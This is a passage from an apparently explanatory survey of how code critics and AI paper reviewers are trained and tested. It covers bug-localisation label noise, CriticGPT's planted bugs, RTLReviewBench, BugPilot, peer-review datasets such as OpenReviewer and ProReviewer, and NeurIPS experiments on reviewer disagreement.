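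Three of the methods also use older reports, so the researchers ran these again after removing the non-bugs from that data as well.

| Method | All test reports | Real bugs only | Real bugs only, older reports cleaned too |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSM | 0.069 | 0.054 | Not applicable |
| BugLocator | 0.341 | 0.314 | 0.311 |
| BLUiR | 0.362 | 0.335 | Not applicable |
| BRTracer | 0.360 | 0.333 | 0.334 |
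| DreamLoc | 0.406 | 0.387 | 0.360 |
| GenLoc | 0.493 | 0.469 | Not applicable |

Removing the non-bugs from the test lowered every score, by 4.68% (DreamLoc) to 21.74% (VSM). Non-bugs seem to be easier to locate because their reports often contain the name of the thing that needs to change. One is a request for a better name for a label that reads "Data Field", and those words appear in the source file, whereas a crash report may share no distinctive words with the faulty code. VSM, which only compares words, benefited most from the non-bugs. They made up about a third of the benchmark but 53% of the reports for which VSM ranked a correct file first.

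The mislabelled reports inflated all six methods' scores but didn't change their order. The scores still fell without those reports when the researchers flipped up to 10% of GPT-4o mini's labels at random. That check can't rule out a systematic error, though. If the model tended to mislabel easily located bugs as non-bugs, removing them would lower the scores too.

Cleaning the older reports lowered BugLocator's score by 0.96% and raised BRTracer's by 0.30%, but it lowered DreamLoc's by 6.98%. DreamLoc is a neural network that learns from past reports, and cleaning removed roughly a third of them. The discarded reports were also useful for its task. A request to rename a label isn't a bug report, but it correctly shows which file a programmer changed in response. Asad and colleagues didn't test removing the same number of reports at random, a comparison Liu and colleagues made with review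 comments, so DreamLoc's loss may come from having less data or from losing useful examples.

A critic that separates faulty code from sound code depends more directly on the "bug" label. The closest evidence comes from defect prediction, in which a model estimates which files contain bugs. Herbold and colleagues trained such a model on SZZ labels and on their own cleaner ones, then tested both versions on the cleaner labels and found no significant difference. When they used SZZ labels for both training and testing, the model looked much worse, and the share of releases for which it could never save a project money rose from 46.3% to 72.4%. Wrong test labels can therefore make a model look worse as well as better.

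Wrong labels may still do harm in training. The model could never save money on 42.4% of releases, even with the cleanest labels, and a model this weak may be unable to benefit from better data. Herbold and colleagues also cite a study in which training on mislabelled reports reduced recall by 32–44%.

### CriticGPT and bugs planted by hand

Planting a bug guarantees that its location is known. OpenAI relied mainly on this method for CriticGPT, a critic built on GPT-4. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug as if they had found it in a review. The contractors also had to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The researchers didn't enforce this rule strictly, but it made the bugs noticeably harder to find.

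Each contractor then ranked three machine-written critiques of the altered code alongside their own description of the bug. A reward model learned to predict the rankings, and CriticGPT learned to write critiques that the reward model scored highly. OpenAI's *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4* explains that contractors could easily tell whether a critique had caught a bug they had inserted.

Without a planted bug, the person ranking the critiques may miss the same fault the critic missed, or be unable to check an obscure claim. Many unaltered answers also contain no serious fault. McAleese and colleagues collected some rankings on unaltered code and found that people agreed less on these and that training on them produced worse critics. The researchers also preferred planted bugs to an existing bug dataset because they wanted faulty code that resembled a language model's output.

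Contractors preferred machine-written critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on planted bugs and 63% of the time on natural errors in ChatGPT's code. Training on planted bugs therefore transferred to natural ones, although the machine's lead was smaller. The people who wrote the human critiques had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each.

Part of that difference may come from how the researchers chose the natural errors. A person had already noticed each one while rating ChatGPT's answers, which selects for errors that people can find. McAleese and colleagues report that the planted bugs were harder for humans to spot and more severe on average.

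CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist. A planted bug makes it easy to check whether a critic found that bug, but someone still has to check the other bugs it reports. Contractors working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer that didn't exist.

### Natural and planted bugs in the same designs

Planting bugs by hand is slow, so many benchmarks use mutations, which are small automatic changes such as swapping an operator. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested whether mutations are as hard to find as natural bugs. The benchmark uses short hardware designs written in Verilog, a language for describing circuits. A model is given a specification and one design, and has to decide without running the design whether it is correct.

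For 42 of the designs, Mahmud had a correct version, a version with a natural bug and a version with a mutation. The natural bugs were mistakes that language models made when trying to write the designs. Twelve models judged every version, giving 504 judgements of each kind of bug.

| | Natural bugs | Mutations |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs missed | 28 of 504 (5.6%) | 9 of 504 (1.8%) |
| Correct designs rejected | 22% | 21% |

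The models missed natural bugs about three times as often as planted ones. Mahmud suggests that this is because a mutation leaves a single visible oddity, while a language model's mistake sits in code generated to look right. Ten of the twelve models showed the same pattern, but the 504 judgements cover only 42 designs, so a few difficult designs could account for much of the gap. The natural bugs were also made by language models, and human programmers may make different mistakes.

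The bottom row shows a larger problem, unrelated to the kind of bug, which is that the models rejected about a fifth of the correct designs. Across the full benchmark of 114 designs, they rejected correct versions 325 times and missed bugs 59 times. False rejection rates ranged from 2% to 59% across models. In some rejections the models misapplied the rules of Verilog, and in others they relied on requirements that weren't in the specification. Instructions to trace the design step by step and give reasons before the verdict raised the accuracy of three models by 11–16 percentage points, mostly by reducing false rejections.

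Natural bugs need checking too. In six of the benchmark's original 120 designs, the "buggy" version was equivalent to the correct one and had failed its test only because of quirks in the simulation. Models were right to accept these six, which accounted for half of all the bugs they had supposedly missed.

Knowing the actual fault also lets researchers check a critic's reasons. Two language models examined the explanations in 1,309 cases where a model had correctly rejected a buggy design. A third model settled disagreements, and a person checked the apparent errors. About 94% of the explanations named the real fault. In one of the failures, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 both rejected a design with a faulty reset, but they objected to a legal piece of Verilog and never mentioned the reset.

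### Bugs made by accident

Developers can also produce natural bugs on demand by letting AI agents make mistakes. In *BugPilot*, Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025) asked agents running Claude Sonnet 4 to add features to existing Python projects without breaking anything. If any of the project's tests failed afterwards, the researchers saved the code as a bug. For comparison, they also told agents to introduce bugs deliberately.

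Claude Sonnet 4 later fixed 41.4% of the accidental bugs, 54.6% of the deliberate ones, and 65.9% of those in SWE-smith, an existing dataset of planted bugs. The accidental bugs also covered a broader range of types, closer to the mix in human-written code. But they may be harder mainly because they came from larger changes, which averaged 4.2 files and a net 416 added lines, compared with 1.3 files and 12 lines for the deliberate bugs. GPT-4o did slightly better on the accidental bugs than on the deliberate ones, so the order of difficulty also depends on the model.

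Sonwane and colleagues used these bugs to train models to repair code, not to criticise it. They first trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 5,621 successful repairs, then trained separate copies of it on about 1,200 more from different sources. They tested the models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from GitHub.

| Source of the extra repairs | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| No extra repairs | 49.9% |
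| Bugs planted by agents on purpose | 49.9% |
| SWE-smith | 50.5% |
| Human commits, reversed to bring back the fault | 50.7% |
| Bugs agents made by accident | 51.9% |

The accidental bugs helped most, but they beat the reversed human commits by only 1.2 percentage points, or about six problems. With a 14-billion-parameter model, the same kind of training on accidental bugs lowered the score from 41.1% to 40.4%. Reinforcement learning on these bugs raised it to 42.2%.

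A developer could try to train a critic on these bugs by pairing the broken code with a description of the fault. *BugPilot* already includes descriptions, but a language model wrote them from the output of the failed tests, so they contain no human judgement. They also cover only faults that the tests detect, while a user can report a fault that no test covers. The supply of bugs also depends on agents continuing to make mistakes. Sonwane and colleagues expect stronger agents to break fewer tests, and suggest that the model being trained generate the bugs itself.

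## How have scientific peer reviews been used to train AI reviewers?

Most criticisms of a scientific paper have no test comparable to running code, which can often confirm a bug. The nearest substitute is the judgement of experts who have read the whole paper, and some venues publish these experts' reviews. Many of the published reviews come from machine learning conferences that use the website OpenReview, and developers have trained AI critics on them to write reviews.

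### What an open review record holds

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) has unusually full peer-review records. According to *What Drives Paper Acceptance?* (2025), the records from 2017 to 2025 include each reviewer's comments, scores and stated confidence, the authors' replies, the later discussion, a meta-review that weighs the reviews, and the decision. Together with the submitted papers, these records can supply at least six kinds of training example.

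| Input | Target | Skill |
|---|---|---|
| Paper | A reviewer's comments | Writing criticism |
| Paper | The reviewers' average score | Grading |
| Paper | Accept or reject | Predicting the decision |
| Paper, review and authors' reply | The reviewer's response | Reconsidering a criticism |
| Paper and criticism | The revised passage | Repairing a fault |
| All the reviews | The meta-review | Weighing conflicting opinions |

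An author's reply can also supply the fix that a reviewer left out. *ActReview* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) matched about 40,000 criticisms of 15,819 papers with the passages in the authors' replies that answered them. GPT-5.4 then rewrote each match as a diagnosis with suggested revisions, worded as if the reviewer had not yet seen a reply. People who checked 500 of the results found 84.8% acceptable.

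In one case, a reviewer complained that a paper didn't justify using two training techniques, SIR and AIR, together. The authors replied that the two do different jobs, and that experiments in the paper and its appendix test AIR with four existing methods. GPT-5.4's version makes good use of the reply by suggesting that the paper explain the different jobs. But it also suggests testing AIR with several existing methods, which the authors had just said they did. Unless they added those experiments after the review, this example trains a critic to ask for something the paper already contains.

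Every example in this dataset also concerns a fault that some reviewer raised, so a critic trained on it gets no examples where the right response is that the paper doesn't have a given fault.

### The version problem

ICLR authors can revise a paper during the discussion, and they upload a final version if it is accepted. If a reviewer writes that a paper lacks an experiment and the authors then add it, pairing the review with the revised paper trains a critic to report the experiment as missing when it is there. *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (2025) had the same problem when using a language model to check whether reviews were correct. Its instructions tell the model to infer the original paper's contents from the authors' replies.

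*From peer review nuances to best practices* (Lu, 2026) measured the changes between versions using 2,054 submissions to EMNLP 2025, a language processing conference that keeps both versions. On a scale where 0 means no change, the median change was 0.31 for methods and results sections and 0.13 for introductions and conclusions. Papers with middling or low initial scores tended to change most in length. The mismatch is therefore likely to be worst for the papers that drew the most criticism, and in methods and results sections, where faults matter most.

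For ICLR 2026, the public version of a paper also depends on the decision. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) explains that the public file is the final version if the paper was accepted and the version reviewers saw if it was rejected. A critic trained to predict decisions from these files could succeed by detecting a page header that names the conference. The researchers cropped the headers, but the accepted papers still contain revisions made after review, and a search of the Internet Archive recovered the reviewed versions of only 16 of them.

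In Lu's data, 29.7% of reviews had a different overall score after the authors replied, but reviewers don't always update their comments to match. Lu asked four models to infer the score from the text of a review. The 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 came within half a point of the initial score most often, 78.8% of the time, while the 9-billion-parameter version did best on the later scores, with 78.2%.

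Developers have tried several ways to recover the version of a paper that its reviewers read. In *Re2*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) took the last version uploaded before each venue's deadline. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues (2026) downloaded ICLR 2026 papers after the decisions came out but before the revised versions appeared. The first method depends on a complete revision history. Lu warns that the histories for ICLR and NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference, may lack the first drafts from 2024 and 2025. ICLR 2026 closed its histories to outsiders.

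The effect on a critic's scores may be small. With author names removed, the two larger models in Lu's study scored final versions only 0.12 and 0.07 points higher than first drafts. Written criticism is probably affected more, because a single added experiment can make a comment false while barely changing the paper's merit.

### From PeerRead to the OpenReview collections

*A Dataset of Peer Reviews (PeerRead)* (Kang, Ammar and colleagues, 2018) introduced the first public collection of peer reviews for use in research. Only about 3,000 of its 14,784 papers come with reviews. The rest are preprints, labelled "accepted" if they later appeared at a major conference and "probably rejected" if they didn't but were posted close to a conference deadline. A paper that was never submitted could therefore count as rejected. Simple classifiers trained on the ICLR papers predicted the decision correctly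 65.3% of the time, compared with 57.6% for always guessing "reject".

Later collections are larger or fuller.

| Dataset | Year | Papers | Reviews | Main source | Authors' replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PeerRead | 2018 | 14,784 | 10,770 | NeurIPS, ICLR, preprints | No |
| NLPeer | 2022 | 5,672 | 11,515 | F1000Research, language conferences | No |
| OpenReviewer | 2024 | 36,000 | 141,000 | ICLR, NeurIPS | No |
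| Re2 | 2025 | 19,926 | 70,668 | 45 conferences and workshops | 53,818 |

Re2 also records how scores changed after the authors replied. It covers 45 venues, but most of its papers are from machine learning, and ICLR and NeurIPS are the largest sources. The supply of reviews is still growing quickly. *Who Pays for Open Review?* (2026) found 18,789 submissions with ratings at ICLR 2026. Of that year's submissions, 13,726 have a decision, mainly because many authors withdrew before getting one.

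Many collections lean heavily towards accepted papers. About 85% of the reviews in PeerRead came from NeurIPS, which at the time published reviews only for papers it accepted. The skew at NeurIPS has barely changed. *Impact of large language models on peer review opinions* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 95% of the NeurIPS papers with public reviews from 2021 to 2024 were accepted, compared with 34% at ICLR from 2017 to 2025. Reviews of accepted papers still contain plenty of criticism, but a critic trained mostly on them will see few faults serious enough to justify rejection. *PRAIB* (2026) samples equal numbers of accepted and rejected papers to offset this, but sampling can't recover the reviews of rejected papers that were never published.

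*FIRSTPASS* (Singh, Luitel and colleagues, 2026) covers other sciences, with 3,668 records from the journal *Nature Communications* split almost evenly between biology, chemistry, neuroscience, physics and earth science. A biology reviewer may ask for a check on contamination, a request that a critic trained on machine learning papers has probably never seen. But these records also cover only accepted papers, and the version problem should be severe because they pair first-round reviews with the published article, which has been through at least two rounds of review.

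Singh and colleagues also trained a model to predict whether a paper would need more than two rounds. It was right 80.5% of the time, compared with about 65% for always guessing "two rounds". They treat the number of rounds as a sign of editors' unresolved concerns, though a paper can also need another round for a minor correction.

### Permission to use reviews

Kang and colleagues asked authors and reviewers at two language conferences for permission and obtained 314 reviews. They copied the other 10,456 from public websites. In *NLPeer*, Dycke, Kuznetsov and Gurevych (2022) objected that OpenReview attached no explicit licence to such reviews, which made reusing them legally doubtful. Their own collection includes only reviews that had an open licence or whose writers had agreed.

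Asking permission affected which papers Dycke and colleagues got. All 476 papers from ACL Rolling Review, a shared reviewing service for language conferences, had been accepted, as had 93% of those from the COLING conference. Most of the collection comes from F1000Research, a multidisciplinary platform that publishes manuscripts before review. Reviewers there unanimously approved only 34% of first drafts. Dycke and colleagues also suspect that people were more willing to donate favourable reviews, since the donated scores lean positive.

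The legal objection is weaker now. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026) reports that OpenReview's terms release reviews and decisions under a Creative Commons licence that allows reuse with credit, and that every ICLR 2026 entry carries it. The papers have various licences, as Ma and colleagues point out, so a developer may be free to redistribute a review but not the paper it discusses. Reviewers also may not have expected their reviews to be used to train a critic, even if the licence allows it.

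ACL Rolling Review still asks for donations of data. Its *Update to ARR Data Collection License Agreements* (2026) covers drafts, reviews and scores from before and after the authors' reply, and authors' complaints about reviews. This would solve the version problem for the papers it covers. However, donated data on papers that weren't accepted stay confidential for two years, so the newest public data will contain only accepted papers.

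### OpenReviewer: imitating the finished review

Idahl and Ahmadi (*OpenReviewer*, 2024) used the most direct method, supervised fine-tuning on finished reviews. They collected reviews from ICLR and NeurIPS from 2022 onwards and downloaded the earliest available version of each paper. For some venues the original anonymous submission was gone, so they used a version with the authors' names, which may include later revisions. They removed appendices and unusually long or short texts, and kept only reviews whose writers were at least fairly confident, which left about 79,000 reviews.

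They then fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on these reviews. The input includes the conference's review form and a set of guidelines, so the critic can follow different forms. Removing the appendices could cause an error like the one in the version problem, because a reviewer's comment on an appendix proof would refer to text the critic can't see.

OpenReviewer gave the same score as at least one human reviewer on 55.5% of 400 newer papers, compared with 23.8% for GPT-4o. General-purpose models scored papers too high, averaging between 6.9 and 8.1 out of 10, while human reviewers averaged 5.4. OpenReviewer also averaged 5.4, and its scores differed from each paper's human average by a mean of 0.96 points.

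This is less impressive than it looks. The human averages appear to have a standard deviation of 1.2. If they follow a bell curve, a critic that gave every paper 5.4 without reading it would have an average error of

$$1.2 \times \sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.96$$

OpenReviewer had clearly learned how harsh reviewers are, but the error alone doesn't show that it could tell good papers from bad. Zhang and colleagues later tested it on 1,000 papers from their own collection. It predicted 59.8% of decisions correctly, slightly below the 60.2% it would have scored by predicting that every paper was accepted. However, about 71% of the papers it favoured had been accepted, so it had some ability to distinguish accepted papers from rejected ones.

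Idahl and Ahmadi also asked GPT-4o which of two machine-written reviews was closer to the human ones. GPT-4o chose OpenReviewer's review in 60% of comparisons with its own reviews and in up to 76% of comparisons with other models' reviews. Idahl and Ahmadi acknowledge that this test assumes reviews are better when they are more like human ones, which may be wrong because conferences do little to check what reviewers write.

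### ProReviewer: reconstructing the investigation

A finished review doesn't record how the reviewer reached its conclusions. A reviewer may read in the introduction that a method is robust across domains, then find that the experiments cover only one, but the review gives just the conclusion. In *ProReviewer*, Fang, Feng and Gurevych (2026) tried to train a critic to carry out the investigation as well.

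At each step, ProReviewer can read a section of the paper, search for a passage or finish, and it can also update a log of claims, questions and notes. In the example above, it would log the robustness claim as "to be verified", read the experiments, and change the status to "weak". The software rejects any strength or weakness in the final review that doesn't cite at least one log entry.

Human reviews don't include the steps that led to them, so Fang and colleagues used a teacher model to generate them. They collected 4,011 ICLR 2025 submissions, 3,610 for training and 401 for validation. They selected detailed reviews by confident reviewers and gave each one, with its paper, to a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters, which generated steps that could have led to the review. The steps had to cover every point in the human review but could add others. This produced 31,312 steps from 1,485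 papers, which the researchers used to fine-tune models with 8 billion parameters.

The next stage was reinforcement learning. The critic writes several reviews of the same paper, and training makes the steps behind the higher-scoring ones more likely. The first phase rewards valid steps, a complete review and a score close to the human average. For a critic's score *ŝ* and a human average *s̄* on a 10-point scale, the last reward is

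$$r = \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{|\hat{s} - \bar{s}|}{9}\right)$$

A critic whose score is one point off gets a reward of 0.89, and one that is three points off still gets 0.67, so this reward barely distinguishes a careful score from a safe guess near the middle. The second phase adds another language model's ratings of technical depth and of how closely the criticisms refer to the paper.

Three other language models rated reviews of 1,000 ICLR 2026 papers for qualities such as depth and usefulness to authors. ProReviewer averaged 0.57 out of 1 across these ratings and score match, compared with 0.55 for the best competing system, which used the 397-billion-parameter model. This test favoured ProReviewer because it had trained on similar ratings. But five experienced reviewers also compared reviews of 50 papers without knowing which system wrote them, and they preferred ProReviewer's to every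 competitor's on three of four qualities.

It is harder to say how much the human reviews contributed. After fine-tuning on the reconstructed steps alone, the critic averaged only 0.19, largely because just 29.2% of its reviews were valid and in the right format. Reinforcement learning, which used only the scores from the human reviews, raised that share to 98.7%. The 397-billion-parameter model averaged 0.60 by following the same procedure with no training. Much of ProReviewer's success therefore seems to come from the log and the step-by-step procedure. Training a second critic on steps that the teacher wrote without seeing a human review would better test what the reviews add.

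The log makes the critic easier to check. Two people examined 120 points from its reviews and found that the cited log entries supported 98.3% of them. But only 87.2% of the entries were faithful to the paper, and misread tables were a common cause of error.

### What the tests miss

A critic can match human scores closely by predicting the average, and one that ranks papers well can match them poorly because its scores are too generous. Fichtl and colleagues compared three general-purpose models with human reviewers on 50 ICLR 2026 submissions.

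| Reviewer | Average score | Correlation with human scores | Accepted papers' lead over rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6.8 | 0.62 | 0.87 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 7.9 | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Qwen3-VL | 7.9 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Humans | 4.3 | Not applicable | 1.53 |

GPT-5's scores were 2.5 points too high, but a developer could subtract that and keep a fairly useful ranking. A similar correction would not make the other two models' scores useful. Not all models score papers higher than humans do. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.4 scored ICLR 2025 papers about half a point lower than humans did, while Llama 3.3 scored them 1.8 points higher.

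A second test counts how many of the human reviewers' criticisms a critic also raises. This favors long reviews, and GPT-5 listed a median of 36 concerns per review, compared with 11 for humans. On ICLR papers, GPT-5 covered 52% of the weaknesses humans had raised, while one human reviewer covered 27% of those raised by the others. When Fichtl and colleagues limited each review to the number of weaknesses a typical human raises, GPT-5 and the human reviewers performed about equally.

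Even with that correction, a critic earns no credit for a valid criticism that no human made, as in the tests on code review comments, but earns full credit for repeating a human's mistake. Such mistakes may be common. *Peerify* (2026) checks claims from reviews against the paper and the authors' reply. Of 300 claims that people verified, the evidence fully supported 77, partly supported 107 and did not support 78. The other 38 were undetermined. Reviewers also often disagree, which limits how much even an excellent critic could overlap with them.

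Using planted errors avoids relying on human opinion. Fang and colleagues used three altered versions of each of 115 papers. Each version contained one logical error, such as a conclusion that no longer followed from its result.

| Critic | Model size (billions of parameters) | Errors found |
|---|---|---|
| ProReviewer | 8 | 27% |
| AI-Scientist-v2 (prompted, no review training) | 397 | 21% |
| ReviewRL (reinforcement learning) | 8 | 17% |
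| DeepReview (fine-tuning only) | 8 | 5% |
| CycleReviewer (fine-tuning only) | 8 | 2% |

All four smaller critics were trained on the same ICLR papers, but the two that only imitated review text found almost no errors. Learning to imitate reviews evidently doesn't teach a model to compare a paper's conclusions with its results. ProReviewer still missed nearly three-quarters of the errors, including some it had noted in its log but left out of the review.

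As in other tests that use only faulty work, the detection rate doesn't measure false alarms. A language model graded whether each review had caught the error, and it sometimes counted a vague comment on the same topic. The planted errors were all contradictions within the paper, so finding them doesn't require the knowledge of earlier research that a reviewer needs to judge whether a result is new.

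## How far do peer reviewers agree, and what do their scores predict?

AI reviewers learn from human reviews, but a paper's scores depend partly on who reviews it. To measure this effect, the NeurIPS organisers have twice sent about a tenth of their submissions to two independent committees.

### One paper, two committees

In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), Cortes and Lawrence revisit the 2014 experiment they ran as the conference's program chairs. They divided the reviewers at random into two committees and chose 170 papers for both to review, of which 166 completed the process. In each committee, every paper had at least three reviewers and an area chair, who oversees the reviews and helps make the decision.

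| | Committee 1 accepted | Committee 1 rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Committee 2 accepted | 22 | 22 |
| Committee 2 rejected | 21 | 101 |

The committees disagreed on 43 papers, or 26%. (The paper's main text gives 25.0%, but its appendix has the correct figure.) Committee 1 accepted 43 papers, and Committee 2 rejected 21 of them, about half. If each committee had accepted a quarter of the papers at random, they would have disagreed on 37.5% and each would have rejected three-quarters of the papers the other accepted. Each committee also rejected about 82% of the papers the other rejected, but chance alone would give 75%.

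The figure of one half is imprecise because each committee accepted so few papers. Cortes and Lawrence estimate that a second committee would accept between 38% and 64% of the papers the first accepted.

The 2021 repeat was about five times larger. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*, report that the committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers (23.0%), compared with 35.1% expected by chance. When one committee accepted a paper, the other rejected it 50.6% of the time. The 882 papers include 118 that their authors withdrew after seeing the reviews, and the 23.0% figure counts these as agreements. Feilian Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, leaves them out and finds a disagreement rate of 26.6%, almost the same as in 2014.

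The committees agreed least about the best papers. One committee recommended 29 papers for talks or "spotlight" presentations and the other recommended 25, but only 3 papers were on both lists. A developer who used these honours to label outstanding work would be training a critic on nearly random labels.

Area chairs and their seniors later compared the two sets of reviews for 99 of the split papers. In 48% of their responses they called the paper borderline, in 45% they stood by their own committee, and in 7% they thought the other committee was right. In some cases one committee had found an incorrect proof or very similar earlier work that the other had missed. Authors may have added to the disagreement, because in 50 cases they replied only to the reviews of the copy with the higher score.

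### What one score contains

Before making decisions in 2014, Cortes and Lawrence adjusted the scores for harsh and generous reviewers. They modelled the score that reviewer *j* gives paper *i* as a sum of three parts:

$$y_{ij} = f_i + b_j + \epsilon_{ij}$$

Here *f* is the paper's quality as all reviewers see it, *b* is the reviewer's usual harshness or generosity, and *ε* is the reviewer's personal opinion of this paper. If *f* is 6 out of 10, a reviewer who usually scores half a point too low but likes this paper 1.5 points more than others do gives it a 7.

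Most reviewers scored about four papers, so the model could estimate how harsh each one was. Fitted to about 6,000 scores, it gave a variance of 1.28 for shared quality, 0.24 for harshness and 1.27 for personal opinion. Subtracting a reviewer's estimated harshness leaves a calibrated score. The reliability of that score is the share of its variance that comes from shared quality:

$$\frac{1.28}{1.28 + 1.27} \approx 0.50$$

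Averaging three reviews leaves the shared quality unchanged but divides the variance of the personal opinions by three:

$$\frac{1.28}{1.28 + 1.27/3} \approx 0.75$$

Reliability is also the expected correlation between two independent measurements of the same kind. The average scores from two committees of three should therefore correlate at about 0.75. The measured correlation was only 0.55, with a standard error of 0.065. Cortes and Lawrence treat this as consistent with the model, but they compare it with 0.50, the prediction for two single reviews.

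Working backwards from the committees gives a lower reliability for one review:

$$\frac{0.55}{3 - 2 \times 0.55} \approx 0.29$$

The 2021 experiment supports the same conclusion. Its committees' average scores correlated at 0.586. Feilian Huang converts this to a single-review reliability of 0.32 if each paper had three reviewers, or 0.26 if each had four.

| Reviews averaged | Reliability from the score model | Reliability from the two committees |
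|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.80 |

Discussion among reviewers probably explains part of the gap. Reviewers on the same committee read each other's reviews and may change their scores to match. If a model uses data from only one committee, its estimate of shared quality includes this convergence, but a second committee may converge on a different score after its own discussion.

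Huang found signs of the same problem in 134,912 public ICLR reviews from 2017 to 2025. A model similar to the 2014 one attributed between 38% and 58% of the variance to quality, depending on the year. Huang used the 2021 model to simulate pairs of four-reviewer committees. The paired committees disagreed on 21.9% of papers, compared with 26.6% in the NeurIPS experiment. Adding randomness to the area chairs' decisions raised the simulated rate to 25.7%, so discussion may not be the only cause. But that randomness can't explain why the simulated committees' average scores were also too similar, with a correlation of 0.669.

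A paper's public reviews agree with each other more than a new set of reviewers would agree with them.

### Training on single reviews

Even a critic that measured every paper's shared quality exactly would correlate with a single calibrated score only at the square root of the reliability, which is 0.71 if the reliability is 0.50 and 0.54 if it is 0.29. Developers should therefore test a critic against the average of several reviews where they can.

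The same limit applies to choosing between papers. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) estimates, from reviews of 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences, that independent reviewers put two papers in the same order 61.0% of the time. It uses this as a realistic standard for an AI judge, but a critic could exceed it. If scores follow a bell curve, 61% agreement implies a reliability of about 0.34, and a critic that ranked papers exactly by the quality reviewers' scores have in common would agree with a single reviewer about 70% of the time.

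Disagreement among reviewers does less harm to a critic that predicts scores than to one that writes reviews. Random differences of opinion act as label noise, so with enough papers a scoring critic can learn something close to reviewers' shared judgment of quality, even from one review per paper. Supervised fine-tuning on written reviews teaches a model to write each review as an individual reviewer would. Suppose a third of reviewers would object that a paper lacks a comparison with an older method. A critic that imitates reviewers perfectly will make the objection in a third of its reviews of that paper, and it may sound as certain as when it points out a fault that every reviewer would notice.

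But the score model can treat a correct judgment as personal opinion. If one reviewer finds a mistake in a proof and gives the paper a 3, while two others miss it and give it a 7, the model attributes the low score mostly to opinion, and averaging the scores hides the most useful of the three reviews. For written criticism, a developer would do better to check whether an unusual objection is true than to discard it because only one reviewer raised it.

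Another option is to prefer confident reviewers. *Paper Quality Assessment based on Individual Wisdom Metrics from Open Peer Review* (2025) found that the correlation between two reviewers' scores at ICLR 2023 rose from 0.24 at a stated confidence of 2 to 0.49 at the maximum of 5. However, only 10% of reviewers chose 5, and confident reviewers tended to give lower scores. Keeping only their reviews would make the data more consistent but harsher. OpenReviewer's training data excluded the least confident reviewers, so it may be slightly skewed in the same way.

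### Do high scores predict influential papers?

Seven years after the 2014 conference, Cortes and Lawrence looked up how often other papers had cited its submissions. They took the logarithm of each count so that a few highly cited papers would not dominate the results. They found citation counts for all 414 accepted papers and for 680 of the 1,264 rejected ones, most of which had appeared at other venues.

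| Papers | Reviewers' judgement | Correlation with citations |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | Quality score | 0.051 (not significant) |
| Accepted | Potential for major impact | 0.16 |
| Accepted | Confidence in the review | 0.25 |
| Rejected | Quality score | 0.22 |

Reviewers' confidence predicted a paper's citations better than their opinion of its quality did. Cortes and Lawrence suggest that clear writing makes reviewers more confident and also attracts citations. They conclude that reviewers were good at identifying weak papers but poor at identifying strong ones. The most-cited rejected paper has more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

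The correlation is lower among accepted papers than rejected ones partly because accepted papers all have fairly high scores, and a correlation shrinks when one of the two quantities varies little. Suppose the correlation across all submissions were 0.30, and the conference accepted the top quarter by score. If the data were normally distributed, the correlation would be about 0.22 among rejected papers and 0.15 among accepted ones. The measured correlation among accepted papers, 0.051, is about two standard errors below 0.15, so reviewers may have been worse at ranking good papers, but the evidence is weaker than it appears from the table.

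In larger samples of accepted papers, review scores have a small correlation with citations. *Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.148 for 4,920 ICLR papers, and between 0.085 and 0.103 for NeurIPS papers from 2021 to 2023. Even at 0.148, scores account for only about 2% of the variation in citations.

Authors may judge their own work better than reviewers do. For *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers*, Su, Collina and colleagues (2025) asked authors with several submissions to ICML 2023, another large machine learning conference, to rank them. The researchers then counted citations over 16 months. For authors with several accepted papers or several rejected ones, the table compares their highest-ranked and lowest-ranked papers. It also makes this comparison using reviewers' final scores.

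| Papers | Ranked by | Average citations, highest | Average citations, lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | Author | 27.4 | 13.8 |
| Accepted | Reviewers | 25.6 | 17.6 |
| Rejected | Author | 12.4 | 6.4 |
| Rejected | Reviewers | 10.0 | 9.2 |

Only the authors' rankings gave statistically significant differences. The most-cited paper, with 979 citations, was its authors' first choice but had an average final score of only 5 out of 10. It strongly affected the averages for accepted papers because it is in the top group in the authors' ranking and the bottom group in the reviewers'. The comparison for rejected papers is therefore more convincing. Authors might also promote their favourite papers more, which would make their rankings partly self-fulfilling, although the result held after adjusting for self-citations and for when authors posted preprints.

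Citation counts can miss papers that change a field's direction, so Fan Huang (2026), in *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*, measured whether the papers citing a work move away from the research it built on. Across ICLR submissions from 2017 to 2025, this measure's correlation with review scores was at most 0.005 in magnitude. The measure's validity is uncertain, because it identified highly cited papers well but did no better than chance at identifying papers that a language model considered disruptive.

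### Why not remove the disagreement?

Cortes and Lawrence warn against treating consistency as the goal of reviewing. Two committees that accepted papers according to the number of references would agree perfectly and still be wrong. Cortes and Lawrence also argue that if errors are unavoidable, it is better for them to vary, because a paper that one committee undervalues may then succeed with another, whereas committees that shared a prejudice would reject the same kind of paper every time. These arguments bear on a developer who could try to make reviews more consistent by averaging scores or discarding unusual opinions.

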